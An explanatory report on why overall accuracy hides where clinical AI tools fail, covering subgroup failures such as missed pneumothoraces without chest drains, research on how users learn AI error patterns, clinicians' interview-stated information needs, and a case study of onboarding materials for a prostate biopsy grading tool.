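# Teaching clinicians where an AI tool fails

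## Why overall accuracy does not tell a clinician when to trust an AI tool

A clinical AI tool analyses patient data, most often an image such as a chest X-ray or a tissue slide, and suggests an answer, such as whether a bone is fractured or what grade a tumour is. The answer is usually advice to a doctor, who looks at the same case and decides whether to follow it. Developers and researchers tend to summarise a tool by its overall accuracy, which is the share of test cases where its answer matches the reference standard. The reference standard is the answer they treat as correct, often the judgement of specialists.

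Overall accuracy helps a hospital choose between two products, but it is much less useful to a doctor deciding about one patient, because errors cluster in certain kinds of cases. A tool that is right nine times in ten may be nearly always right on one kind of case and right only about half the time on another. A subgroup is a set of cases that share a feature, such as crushed tissue or an X-ray from a portable machine. A limitation is a describable kind of case or condition in which a particular model is wrong more often than usual or can't be used at all.

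A doctor who doesn't know an AI tool's limitations may follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). Deferral means accepting the AI's answer in place of one's own. The number that matters to patients is team accuracy, which is how often the final decision is right when a person decides with the AI's help.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 cases, 900 ordinary and 100 unusual. The AI is right on 94% of the ordinary cases and 54% of the unusual ones, which comes to 90% overall. The clinician is right on 85% of each. The table gives expected numbers of correct decisions, which is why some end in .5.

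| How the clinician decides | Right on 900 ordinary cases | Right on 100 unusual cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always alone | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| Always follows the AI | 846 | 54 | 900 |
| Follows the AI on ordinary cases only | 846 | 85 | 931 |
| The same, but recognises only half of the unusual cases | 846 | 69.5 | 915.5 |
| The same, but recognises every unusual case and takes 5% of ordinary ones for unusual | 842 | 85 | 927 |
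| The same, with both mistakes | 842 | 69.5 | 911.5 |

The AI is the same in the second and third rows, so the 31 extra correct decisions come entirely from knowing where it is weak. Missing half of the unusual cases halves that gain. False alarms do less harm here, because each one lowers the chance of being right from 94% to 85%, while each unusual case the clinician catches raises it from 54% to 85%. This depends on the numbers chosen. If the clinician were right on only 60% of unusual cases, recognizing every one would add six correct decisions, and false alarms on 5% of ordinary cases would cancel four of them.

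Two measures describe how much a subgroup matters. Coverage is the subgroup's share of all the model's errors. The AI makes 100 errors, 46 of them on unusual cases, so the coverage of unusual cases is 46%. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers per right answer within the subgroup. The AI gets 46 unusual cases wrong and 54 right, so their error ratio is about 0.85, compared with about 0.06 for ordinary cases.

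Researchers sometimes test users on error anticipation, meaning how often they correctly predict whether the AI will be right or wrong on a case. In the example, a clinician who predicts "wrong" for every unusual case and "right" for the rest scores 892 out of 1,000. A clinician who has learned nothing and always predicts "right" scores 900, because the AI is right on most unusual cases. The first clinician should still decide the unusual cases alone, because that choice depends on how the AI's accuracy on them compares with the clinician's own.

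Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give the general condition for a human-AI team to be more accurate than either member. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the team keeps any answer that both members share. If the AI is more accurate overall than the human, the team beats both exactly when the human's overrides of the AI are right more often than wrong. In the clinic above, if the clinician's and the AI's errors are independent, they disagree on about 47 of the 100 unusual cases, and the clinician is right in 39 of those. They disagree on about 173 of the ordinary cases, and the clinician is right in only 46. Overriding the AI in every disagreement would therefore raise accuracy on the unusual cases but lower it on the ordinary ones.

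The same condition separates success from failure in the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed. Clinicians using AI outperformed both unaided clinicians and the AI alone in only three of the seven studies. In a study of knee MRI scans, radiologists kept their own reading when a simulated AI disagreed 440 times, and were right in 202. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% without the AI and 80% for the AI alone. Endoscopists judging colorectal lesions kept their own judgement against a real tool 1,205 times and were right in 954. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% without the tool and 73% for the tool alone. But because these endoscopists were more accurate than the tool, their own judgement was likely to be right in a disagreement even if they had no idea where the tool failed. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised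 in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever was better, the people or the AI alone.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Many tools already come with explanations or confidence scores that seem to help clinicians decide when to trust them. An explanation gives reasons for one output, as text or as a coloured map over the image, and a confidence score is a number attached to that output. A limitation describes a whole class of cases, and somebody has to compare many outputs with the reference standard to find it.

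In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) audited five small, openly available models that take images and produce text. They asked the models yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, a collapsed lung in which air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered "no" for all 432 X-rays labelled with a pneumothorax. Their explanations were fluent and specific, describing well-expanded lung fields and no abnormal air. On a set split evenly between X-rays with and without a pneumothorax, Qwen's average confidence was 97.6%, but its accuracy was 50%.

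A doctor reading one of those answers would see no sign of a problem in the explanation or the score. A one-sentence warning that the model does not report pneumothorax would be more useful than both. These models are small and well behind the best of 2026, so the size of the failure is a poor guide to current products. But a much larger version of Qwen found only 19 of the 432, so scale alone did not fix the problem in that line of models.

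Better confidence scores are not enough to tell a clinician when to trust an AI tool, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that both parties are calibrated, so that of the cases to which a party gives an 80% chance of disease, 80% do have it. They then consider every fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into one yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or going with the more confident party. Any such rule, unless it in effect always defers to the same party, will in some settings be less accurate than the worse of the two. This is because calibration holds over all cases together, and among the cases where the doctor disagrees, the true rate of disease behind the AI's "95%" may be far from 95%. The one exception is when a party is completely certain, because a calibrated party is then never wrong. Otherwise,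 Peng and colleagues argue, a team needs either independent judgements, which nobody can guarantee between a doctor and an AI, or knowledge of where each party does better, which includes knowledge of the AI's limitations.

### Subgroups that the average hides

The 54% in the worked example is invented, but real models have similar weak spots. The standard reference is *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). Hidden stratification means that a diagnosis contains unlabelled subgroups, on which a model may do much worse than its average. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several visually different diseases, and the most common ones have the most influence on the model's overall score.

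Their most worrying case is a model that detected pneumothorax on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed often had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the trapped air out. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the team measured the model's AUC again. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. The model's positive reports were right 90% of the time in the subgroup with drains and 60% of the time in the subgroup without them.

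A drain treats a pneumothorax, so the model did best on patients whose doctors had already found the problem. These patients were at little risk, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The overall figure stayed respectable because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that the drain may not explain the whole gap, since small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough that radiologists often miss them too.

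The same paper reports that a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones, missing about four of only 38. Across its datasets, the paper links poor performance on subgroups to four causes: few examples, unreliable labels, features that are hard to see, and misleading cues like the drain. It also found that simple clustering could partly separate cases with a drain from those without one, with no doctor reviewing the images, an early example of automated subgroup discovery.

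Later work has found the drain effect again, though not everywhere. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight newer image models, six built for medicine and two for general use, and concluded that such models also used chest drains as a shortcut for classifying pneumothorax. In their images, 74% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 11% of those without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, measured a much smaller gap in another model, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, although some of their drain labels were wrong. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues, in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, reported an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax from a network trained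 on a far wider range of findings, and concluded that such a model can resist the problem.

A commercial product in routine use had different weaknesses. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) checked Fujifilm's CXR-AID against CT scans at the University of Tokyo Hospital, using X-rays of patients lying on their backs. The software found 97.4% of large pneumothoraces and 44.9% of small ones, and 69.5% of those in the upper lung and 37.5% of those in the lower. It also did worse when the patient lay rotated. Chest drains made no visible difference, as they were present in 45% of the pneumothoraces it found and 42% of those it missed, though with 114 pneumothoraces the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, a doctor who had read the 2020 paper and watched for this software's errors on X-rays without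 a drain would have been watching for the wrong thing, so a description of a limitation has to name the model it applies to.

The problem extends beyond collapsed lungs to mammography. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion, breast tissue pulled out of its normal pattern, raised the risk that a model would miss an abnormality. Breast density and race had no significant link with misses.

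A failure pattern is a description in words of a subgroup on which the AI performs poorly, such as "pneumothorax without a chest drain". *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses the term "behaviour description" for a short statement to users of how the AI performs on a named subgroup. Onboarding is whatever users are told and shown about a specific tool before they work with it. All of this is meant to shape the user's mental model, which is their own picture of when the AI is right or wrong.

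### Which errors people can learn

People form a mental model of an AI tool whether or not anyone teaches them one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to show that the quality of this model depends partly on the AI. They define an AI's error boundary as the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong, and propose that two properties make a boundary learnable. The first is parsimony, which means the boundary is simple to state. For example, "wrong for older patients with high blood pressure" is simpler than "wrong for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low". The second is consistency, which they call being non-stochastic and which means the AI always fails inside the described region and never outside it.

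The game was not medical, and its players were online workers, 25 for each version. Objects of varying shape, size and colour came down an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. The player could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to have the right answer computed. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and the button paid nothing, so accepting made sense only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so the only thing players could learn was when Marvin failed.

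Players learned with practice. One player, whose Marvin failed on all small circles, first decided that small red circles were the problem, lost money on small blue ones, and worked out the full rule only after about 45 rounds. Scores were higher when one combination of features described the errors than when two did, and they generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fit the error description and on no others, players still improved over time, though more slowly at 70%. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fit and 15% of those that didn't, the share of players choosing the better action stayed near half.

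That last result needs some care. With a 15% error rate outside the region, accepting Marvin's answer there earned an average of one cent, so players had little reason to work out the difference. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as probable spam, which makes the learning curves look better. And every player found out immediately whether Marvin had been right, which few clinicians do.

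Clinical errors most resemble those in the version that players failed to learn. In the thousand-case example, the AI fails on 46% of unusual cases and 6% of ordinary ones, but ordinary cases are so common that more than half of all errors (54 of 100) fall outside the pattern. The chest-drain weakness involves only one feature, but it is just as inconsistent. Clinicians learn such patterns slowly from experience alone, which is a good reason to tell them about a limitation instead of leaving them to discover it. It is also a reason for hospitals to consider a model's error pattern before buying it. Bansal and colleagues argue that a slightly less accurate model can make a better team with its user if its errors are simpler and more consistent, and that updates should avoid new errors where users have learned to trust the old version.

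People who know the rule behind an AI's failure can use it to prevent the failure, as well as to decide when to ignore the AI. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) planted failure rules in an AI that fought battles in a video game. One rule made the AI fail whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood a rule like this could use their own units to draw the enemy out of that corner and so avoid the failure. A clinical equivalent would be retaking an X-ray because the patient lay rotated.

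### When knowing a limitation helps

Knowing an AI tool's limitation improves a clinician's decision only if the clinician can recognise a case where it applies, has a better alternative to the AI's answer, and remembers the limitation in time.

Some true limitations are useless as warnings because clinicians can't tell when they apply. The biggest gap that Nakamura and colleagues found was between large and small pneumothoraces, and they measured size on CT. When the software marks nothing on an X-ray, a doctor can't tell that it shows a small pneumothorax without having already found it. But anyone can see that a patient is rotated before deciding whether to believe the software. Other failures may depend on properties of the image that people can't see. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that sorting test cases by recorded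 attributes misses failures that come from the image signal itself. Clinicians mostly can't act on a weakness like that, though developers can.

Whether to trust the tool also depends on how good the alternative is. The worked example assumed that the clinician was right on 85% of cases of every kind, which is generous because hard cases are often hard for everybody. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in screening mammography, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are difficult for AI too. If the clinician in the example were right on only 54% of unusual cases, recognising every one of them would gain nothing. In the Tokyo study, the software alone found 61.0% of pneumothoraces, while residents working without it found 46.8% and experts 65.6%. The readers saw different sets of images, so the comparison is rough, but "use your own judgement" is plainly better advice for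 the experts than for the residents. For a resident, the better alternative may be a senior colleague or a CT scan.

Memory is the least studied of the three, though trials that give doctors deliberately wrong AI advice bear on it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a running record of known failures on the screen might let users cope with more complicated error boundaries. A clinician who recognises every unusual case but remembers the limitation only half the time makes the same 915.5 correct decisions as one who always remembers it but recognises only half of those cases. The two rates multiply, so someone who recognises 80% of the unusual cases and remembers the limitation in 80% of those keeps about 20 of the 31 extra correct decisions.

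## What clinicians ask to be told about an AI tool

The best-known account of what doctors want to know before using an AI tool is *Hello AI* (2019). Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, about an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. The interviews took place before, during and after the pathologists saw predictions from a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most image-reading tools. The pathologists wanted to know about the model as a whole, not just the reasons for individual predictions, and they wanted this information before using the model to make any decisions.

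### What the pathologists wanted to know

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sorted these requests into groups when writing training materials for a tool that grades prostate biopsies. One group covered the model's strengths and limitations. The pathologists wanted to know how well the model did overall and how well it did where doctors most need help, on tissue that pathologists themselves find hard, such as crushed samples.

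Clinicians asked what information the model uses, for example whether it has the patient's history. A model that receives only the slide can't account for an earlier treatment that changed the tissue.

Clinicians also asked whose judgement the model had learned from. Pathologists often disagree about prostate grades, so the reference standard depends on whose grades were used. A model that agrees with urology specialists is more useful to a general pathologist than one that agrees with other generalists.

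Clinicians also asked whether the model grades strictly or leniently. Two models can be equally accurate while one makes most of its errors by grading too high and the other by grading too low. A doctor should be more sceptical of a high grade from the first model than from the second.

Finally, the pathologists asked what the developers had optimised the model to do. Developers can tune a model for sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it flags) or specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears), and raising one usually lowers the other. The pathologists also wanted to know whether the developers had built the model to work alone or with a doctor, and whether they had aimed it at mistakes people commonly make.

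Only the question about strengths and limitations covers limitations directly, but a doctor can guess at some from the other answers. For example, a model that isn't given the patient's history will probably struggle when the diagnosis depends on it. These guesses need checking, because even the well-known chest-drain weakness did not show up in Fujifilm's software.

### Getting to know a colleague

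The pathologists in *Hello AI* compared consulting an AI tool with asking a colleague for a second opinion. Doctors build up a mental model of the colleagues they consult, including the standards each colleague applies and how well those fit their own way of diagnosing. If Dr A knows that Dr B grades most tumours a little high, A can be fairly sure of a lower grade from B in a borderline case, but learns very little from a higher one. Doctors have no such history with a new AI tool, and answers to most of the pathologists' questions would give them some of that knowledge in advance.

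Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed health professionals who mostly worked in stroke rehabilitation. All of them considered a colleague's experience and knowledge when deciding whom to consult, and several said that trust grew over repeated contact. Some therefore wanted a trial period with the AI rather than having to rely on one accuracy figure at the start.

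Comparing an AI tool to a colleague has limits. A colleague can ask about the patient or admit to being unsure, and usually makes mistakes that another doctor would recognise. A colleague's habits also change slowly, while a software update can change a model's behaviour overnight. However, it is easier to learn how strict an AI tool is, because its developers can run it on thousands of cases and measure this exactly.

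### Other tools and other specialties

Three studies put similar questions to other doctors. Mingels and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked about decision tools in general. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, asked about a tool that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, asked about a planned tool for deciding who needs a biopsy. All three studies, like Lee and colleagues, used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can depart from it. Half of Kuang and colleagues' doctors took part in focus groups instead.

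| Study | Who took part | What they had seen of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 12 health professionals, mostly therapists, and 4 students | A tutorial on a model that judges stroke patients' exercises, and one new case |
| Mingels and colleagues | 8 clinicians and 8 AI experts in the Netherlands | Sample documents describing a model from a public repository |
| Kuang and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors at one clinic in Singapore | The tool itself, which all had used with patients |
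| Koshmanova and colleagues | 11 physicians in Belgium (and 16 patients) | A description of the planned tool, though 7 of the physicians had used other AI |

Clinicians in all four studies wanted evidence that somebody had tested the tool properly, but the usual figures didn't help them much. Most of Lee and colleagues' participants found it hard to say how accurate an AI would have to be before they would consider using it. Those who named a figure mostly said between 80% and 90%, and one didn't know whether that was possible. Another said that 70 to 80% might do if a therapist made the final assessment, but that an AI working alone would need at least 95%. Participants found it easier to use a comparison with people, such as how often two therapists agree. A clinician in Mingels and colleagues' study pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still bad if its balance of sensitivity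 and specificity is wrong for the question.

The Dutch clinicians cared most about which patients the developers had trained the model on. One asked whether a model trained only on patients at one stage of cancer spread would still be suitable for a patient at the next stage. Lee and colleagues' participants asked similar questions about stroke severity and muscle tone. Participants in *Hello AI* cared more about whose judgement the model had learned from. This difference probably comes from the tools. Most of the Dutch clinicians had experience with models that predict what will happen to a patient, and such a model can learn from what actually happened, so it doesn't need anyone's opinion as the reference standard.

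Doctors in Singapore also raised strictness, complaining that the X-ray tool "overcalled", or marked too many things as abnormal. It did so because the clinic had lowered the score at which the tool calls an X-ray abnormal, to avoid misses. At that setting, a local test found a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. If 200 of every 1,000 X-rays were truly abnormal, the tool would flag 186 of those along with 226 normal ones. Fewer than half of its "abnormal" results would then be right, compared with nearly 98% of its "normal" results. A doctor who knows this can rely on a "normal" result and treat an "abnormal" one as a reason to look again.

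In that example the tool flags 41% of X-rays, but over ten weeks at the clinic it flagged 70% (410 of 587). If it was as accurate there as in the test, about 64% of the clinic's X-rays must have been abnormal, which seems high for primary care. The complaint about overcalling may therefore reflect more false alarms than expected from the test, though interviews can't confirm that.

### Weaknesses that doctors name themselves

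The Singapore doctors also described weaknesses that don't appear in any accuracy figure. The tool does not compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones. When a lung infection is clearing up, the doctor wants to know that the shadow has shrunk, but the tool marks the area as abnormal again. It also has no information about the patient's symptoms, and doctors can't discuss a case with it as they would with a radiologist. One doctor could not make a decision when the heat map, which colours suspicious areas, lit up all over the image.

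The missing comparison is a nearly ideal limitation to tell people about, because any doctor can recognise a follow-up X-ray and a radiologist's reading is an obvious alternative to the tool's.

A Belgian radiologist complained instead that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." A doctor might keep two diagnoses open, but the tool gives one answer, which can look more certain than it is. The physicians thought AI could be most valuable in these uncertain cases, but they also trusted it least there. Confidence scores would help only if somebody had checked them on difficult cases.

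Participants in Lee and colleagues' study wanted to know how the model would handle borderline cases, movements that are hard to judge (such as a patient compensating with the shoulder blade), and practical problems (such as a second person in front of the camera). These are good questions, but they are guesses about where such a model might fail, whereas the Singapore doctors were reporting what had happened to them.

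Clinicians don't agree on how strictly a tool should enforce its limits. Some of the AI experts that Mingels and colleagues interviewed thought it safest for the software to block predictions for patients it was not built for. Some clinicians objected that this decision was theirs. One noted that a 72-year-old patient may be unusually fit for that age, so a strict age limit would exclude people for whom the prediction might be good. Opinions on pop-up warnings were also divided, because doctors already see so many.

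### Why they want to know

One reason is that the doctor answers for the decision. *Hello AI* predates most of the current debate about liability, but the subject comes up often in later studies. A radiologist in Belgium was uneasy about being liable for a system that radiologists can neither change nor audit. In Singapore, worries about legal responsibility made doctors less willing to rely on the AI alone, even though a radiologist still read every X-ray. The physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026), discussing a tool that recommends drugs, wanted its outputs to come with the contact details of experts who could check them independently. One explained that failing to follow the correct guidelines is malpractice, so a doctor who doubts the AI wants somebody who knows the literature better to check its output.

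The information doctors want for their own protection may differ from the information that leads to the best decision. A list of known weaknesses gives a doctor a respectable reason to override the tool, and a worried doctor may override it too often. The list could therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

Doctors also want to know what to do when they disagree with the tool. Cai and colleagues found that pathologists could do little with standard measures such as precision, the share of the model's positive results that are correct, partly because they didn't know their own error rates on different kinds of cases. They wanted figures that started from their own first impression. For example, if they think a tumour is grade group 2, how likely are they to be grading too high, and how likely is the model to be? That is the right question, but to answer it, developers have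 to measure the doctors' error rates as well as the model's, which this team went on to do.

The pathologists reacted far more strongly to the idea of missed tumours than to false alarms. A pathologist will review whatever the model marks, but nothing draws attention to a tumour it misses. Pathologists who tried a prototype in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) had the same preference, and liked being able to click through the extra findings and reject them. The Singapore doctors, whose tool was also tuned to miss less and raise more false alarms, were less enthusiastic. They often waited for the radiologist's report when it flagged something. False alarms are more of a burden for general doctors, who can't dismiss them at a glance as a specialist can.

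A third reason is to be less startled by odd errors. An image model is trained to match visual patterns with labels, without any knowledge of biology, so it may draw a line through the middle of a single gland and label one half cancerous and the other healthy. No pathologist would make that error, and someone who sees it without warning may stop trusting the model altogether, even if it is reliable on most other cases. Warnings carry some risk, though, because users who have learned to excuse strange output may also excuse a mistake that matters.

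### Stated wants and actual needs

These interviews are good evidence of what clinicians want to be told, but none of them tested whether having that information leads to better decisions. Some of it seems unlikely to help much. One Dutch clinician wanted to know how many patients were in the training data, to estimate how good the model was. More data usually helps, but clinicians can learn little from the number alone about how well a model performs on crushed tissue or follow-up X-rays.

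A Singapore doctor was reassured by a briefing on the X-ray tool's high sensitivity, reasoning that a "normal" result was most likely right. The negative predictive value, not sensitivity, measures how often "normal" results are right, and it depends on how common abnormalities are. In the local test it was 91.3%, so about one "normal" result in eleven was wrong. This implies that roughly half of the test X-rays were abnormal. With fewer abnormal X-rays the value would be higher, as in the example of 1,000 above. The doctor's conclusion may well have been true, but it didn't follow from the briefing.

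People can also feel informed about a tool without understanding it well. After explaining how their model worked, Lee and colleagues showed participants the measurements for one new patient and asked them to guess the model's three yes-or-no outputs. The participants had followed the general ideas of the tutorial, but only three of the 16 guessed all three outputs correctly. As a group, they got 29 of 48 guesses right, compared with the 24 expected from coin tosses. People with more experience of technology did no better. One patient is a very small test, but without it the researchers would have had only the participants' own impressions of how much they understood.

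Watching clinicians respond to real predictions reveals needs that a general question misses. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a video of the infant moving. Its developers expected clinicians to ask for technical explanations of how the model works. They then saw clinicians who disagreed about one infant replay ten seconds of the video and look at it together. This gave the developers the idea of plotting the model's estimate for every five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the stretches with high scores and judge the movements themselves. One user was pleased to be able to compare "what I see with what the model sees". Clinicians probably wouldn't have asked for that graph in an interview about explanations.

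Conversely, a feature can sound helpful but prove unhelpful when people try it. The xPath prototype included saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the output. In several cases the maps failed to explain the result and confused the pathologists.

Seeing a completed report can help clinicians specify what they want to know about an AI tool. The Dutch clinicians began with a general worry about whether the training patients resembled their own. After they saw a sample report with a section on class imbalance (how unevenly the training data covers different groups), several said they needed this information, although they found the section too technical. The AI experts had raised class imbalance without prompting. Mingels and colleagues suspect that many clinicians didn't know enough about AI to express their needs fully, which is a problem for any study that relies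 on asking them. The *Hello AI* team interviewed people before, during and after they saw predictions, so it could at least catch questions that arose only once people had predictions to react to.

Researchers sometimes use think-aloud sessions, in which a clinician works through a case with the tool and says every thought aloud. This catches confusion that the clinician would have forgotten by the time of an interview, though talking may also change how a person reads the case. In a focus group, one doctor's story can remind another of a similar one, but junior doctors may not want to contradict their seniors. Kuang and colleagues kept juniors apart from their supervisors, and every theme came up in both the groups and the interviews. However, one of the researchers had overseen the tool's introduction. That researcher stopped attending after two sessions, but the doctors all knew of the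 connection and may have been polite.

The samples are small, and the participants are probably keener on AI than most doctors. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians and 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time. Doctors too busy for an interview might also prefer a single sentence of warning to a full account of the training data. Interviews with so few people can show that a concern exists but not how common it is.

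The main concerns arise in actual use. Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues (2024), in *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI*, reviewed 25 studies of professionals whose workplaces had introduced AI tools, and excluded studies of hypothetical use. The most frequent themes were whether users understood the tool, whether they trusted it and whether it added anything to their own judgement.

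Showing clinicians real predictions can also leave failures unseen, because a session covers only a few cases. In the clinic described earlier, the AI gets 46 unusual cases wrong in every 1,000 cases of all kinds. A clinician who tries it on five cases picked at random has about a one in five chance of seeing at least one of those errors, and might not recognise it as an error. Researchers can improve the odds by picking cases that the model gets wrong, but only if they have already found its failures.

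## One tool from first interviews to retraining: grading prostate biopsies

Cai and colleagues' 2021 case study describes how a development team at Google asked pathologists what they wanted to know, then changed its model and tested the result. The interviews in *Hello AI* had shown what pathologists would ask, but when the team began writing training materials for users, it found that it couldn't answer some of those questions. Working out the answers led the team to change the model as well as the materials.

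The tool grades prostate cancer in needle biopsies, which are thin cores of tissue. It displays its predictions over the digital slide, and the pathologist can hide them. Pathologists grade this cancer by the arrangement of its glands, using Gleason patterns that run from 3 (closest to normal) to 5 (furthest from it). They add two patterns to make a score, and the scores fall into five grade groups. Grade group 1 is 3+3, where all the cancer is pattern 3. Grade group 2 is 3+4, where most of the cancer is pattern 3 and some is pattern 4, so a few glands can decide between the two groups.

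### Labels that recorded only grades

Pathologists asked how the model handled crushed tissue, artefacts (damage or marks left by taking and preparing the sample) and particular growth patterns. One such pattern was cribriform cancer, in which tumour cells form a sheet with holes, like a sieve.

The team did not know how accurate the model was on crushed tissue, because nobody had recorded which test slides were crushed. The labels included only the Gleason grade, which was all the model had to predict.

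A model could grade every slide correctly without showing doctors which cancers are cribriform. According to *Finding Holes*, a paper on detecting cribriform cancer with AI, this cancer always counts as at least pattern 4, so a grade label groups it with other cancers of that pattern. Yet its presence now rules out active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a cancer and delay or avoid treating it. Pathologists also under-report it and often disagree about it.

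Labelling takes a lot of expert time, and the pathologists' request alone was not enough to get it done. The team added labels for subtypes, including artefacts and the different forms of the highest-grade cancer, only later, when the model had almost stopped improving and they suspected that targeting particular kinds of error would help. Engineers used the labels to improve the model, and the people writing the onboarding materials used them to report how it did on each subtype.

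An answer might have taken less work than the team feared, because measuring a weakness requires subtype labels only on the test slides, while retraining requires them on many training slides. In the chest-drain study described earlier, a radiologist labelled the test images for drains after the model was finished, which was enough to reveal the gap. A team that wants to do both also has to keep some labelled slides out of training, because testing a model on slides it was trained on overstates its accuracy. The team then has to measure again after retraining, or the onboarding materials will describe the old model.

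Later work suggests that the pathologists asked about the right things. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, two pathologists reviewed cancers that a different model had missed. Three were high-grade, and all three slides had marked crushing and folded tissue. Crushing is therefore a plausible cause, though calculating the model's error rate on crushed slides would also require counting the ones it got right. The reviewers also thought these cancers looked atypical, which may partly explain why the model missed them.

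A commercial product also has gaps in its labels. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, studied Paige Prostate in routine use at three English hospitals. The tool's developers did not train it to tell cribriform cancer from other pattern 4 cancer, so a pathologist has to look for cribriform cancer unaided. They also did not train it to recognise atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) as a separate category. ASAP is a small area that looks suspicious but falls short of a cancer diagnosis.

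In the two main phases with AI, the tool gave an all-clear to 17 cases that pathologists finally reported as cancer or ASAP. These were 15 of about 55 ASAP cases and two of about 744 cancers. The pathologists had seen the AI's output before they settled on a final diagnosis, so the figures leave out any cancer that both the AI and the pathologists missed. Pathologists also disagree a good deal about what counts as ASAP. Even so, anyone who knew which categories the developers had trained the tool on could have guessed that most of its misses would be ASAP.

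### Turning metrics into advice

Pathologists also wanted to know when to rely on the model and when on themselves. The engineers had already started comparing it with general pathologists working alone, to find out how good it was. The results for each grade showed that the model was especially useful for telling grade group 1 from grade group 2. General pathologists tended to grade group 1 cancers as group 2.

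The team turned this result into advice that starts from the doctor's own first impression, as the pathologists had asked. If a doctor is unsure between groups 1 and 2 and the AI suggests group 1, the doctor should consider that suggestion carefully, because they may be about to grade too high.

How often the AI is right when it disagrees with a doctor depends partly on the doctor's own error rate, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a general pathologist leans towards group 2 on 100 biopsies, and specialists would put 20 of them in group 1. The AI calls group 1 on 80% of those 20 and, wrongly, on 10% of the other 80. It therefore disagrees with the pathologist 24 times and is right in 16 of them. Suppose a specialist using the same AI is wrong on only five of 100 such biopsies. The AI then disagrees about 13 or 14 times and is right in four. A disagreement ought to make the general pathologist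 think again, but most of the specialist's disagreements with the AI are false alarms. Cai and colleagues' advice came from measurements of general pathologists and should be checked before it is passed on to specialists.

The advice is for the pathologist to look again, not necessarily to accept the AI's grade. Browning and colleagues' results support this. In one phase of their study, specialists settled on a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and certain disagreements went to a further opinion or extra tests. This changed the report for 21 of 386 patients, and 19 of those changes were to the grade group. In 10 of the 19, the final grade differed from the AI's. For example, one cancer went from group 3 to group 2 after the AI had called it group 4.

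Advice like this can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. Browning and colleagues note that the line between groups 1 and 2 matters less to the choice between surveillance and radical treatment since clinical guidelines changed. Of their 19 grade changes, none crossed that line and nine crossed the line between groups 2 and 3. For two of those nine patients, the change affected whether surveillance was an option.

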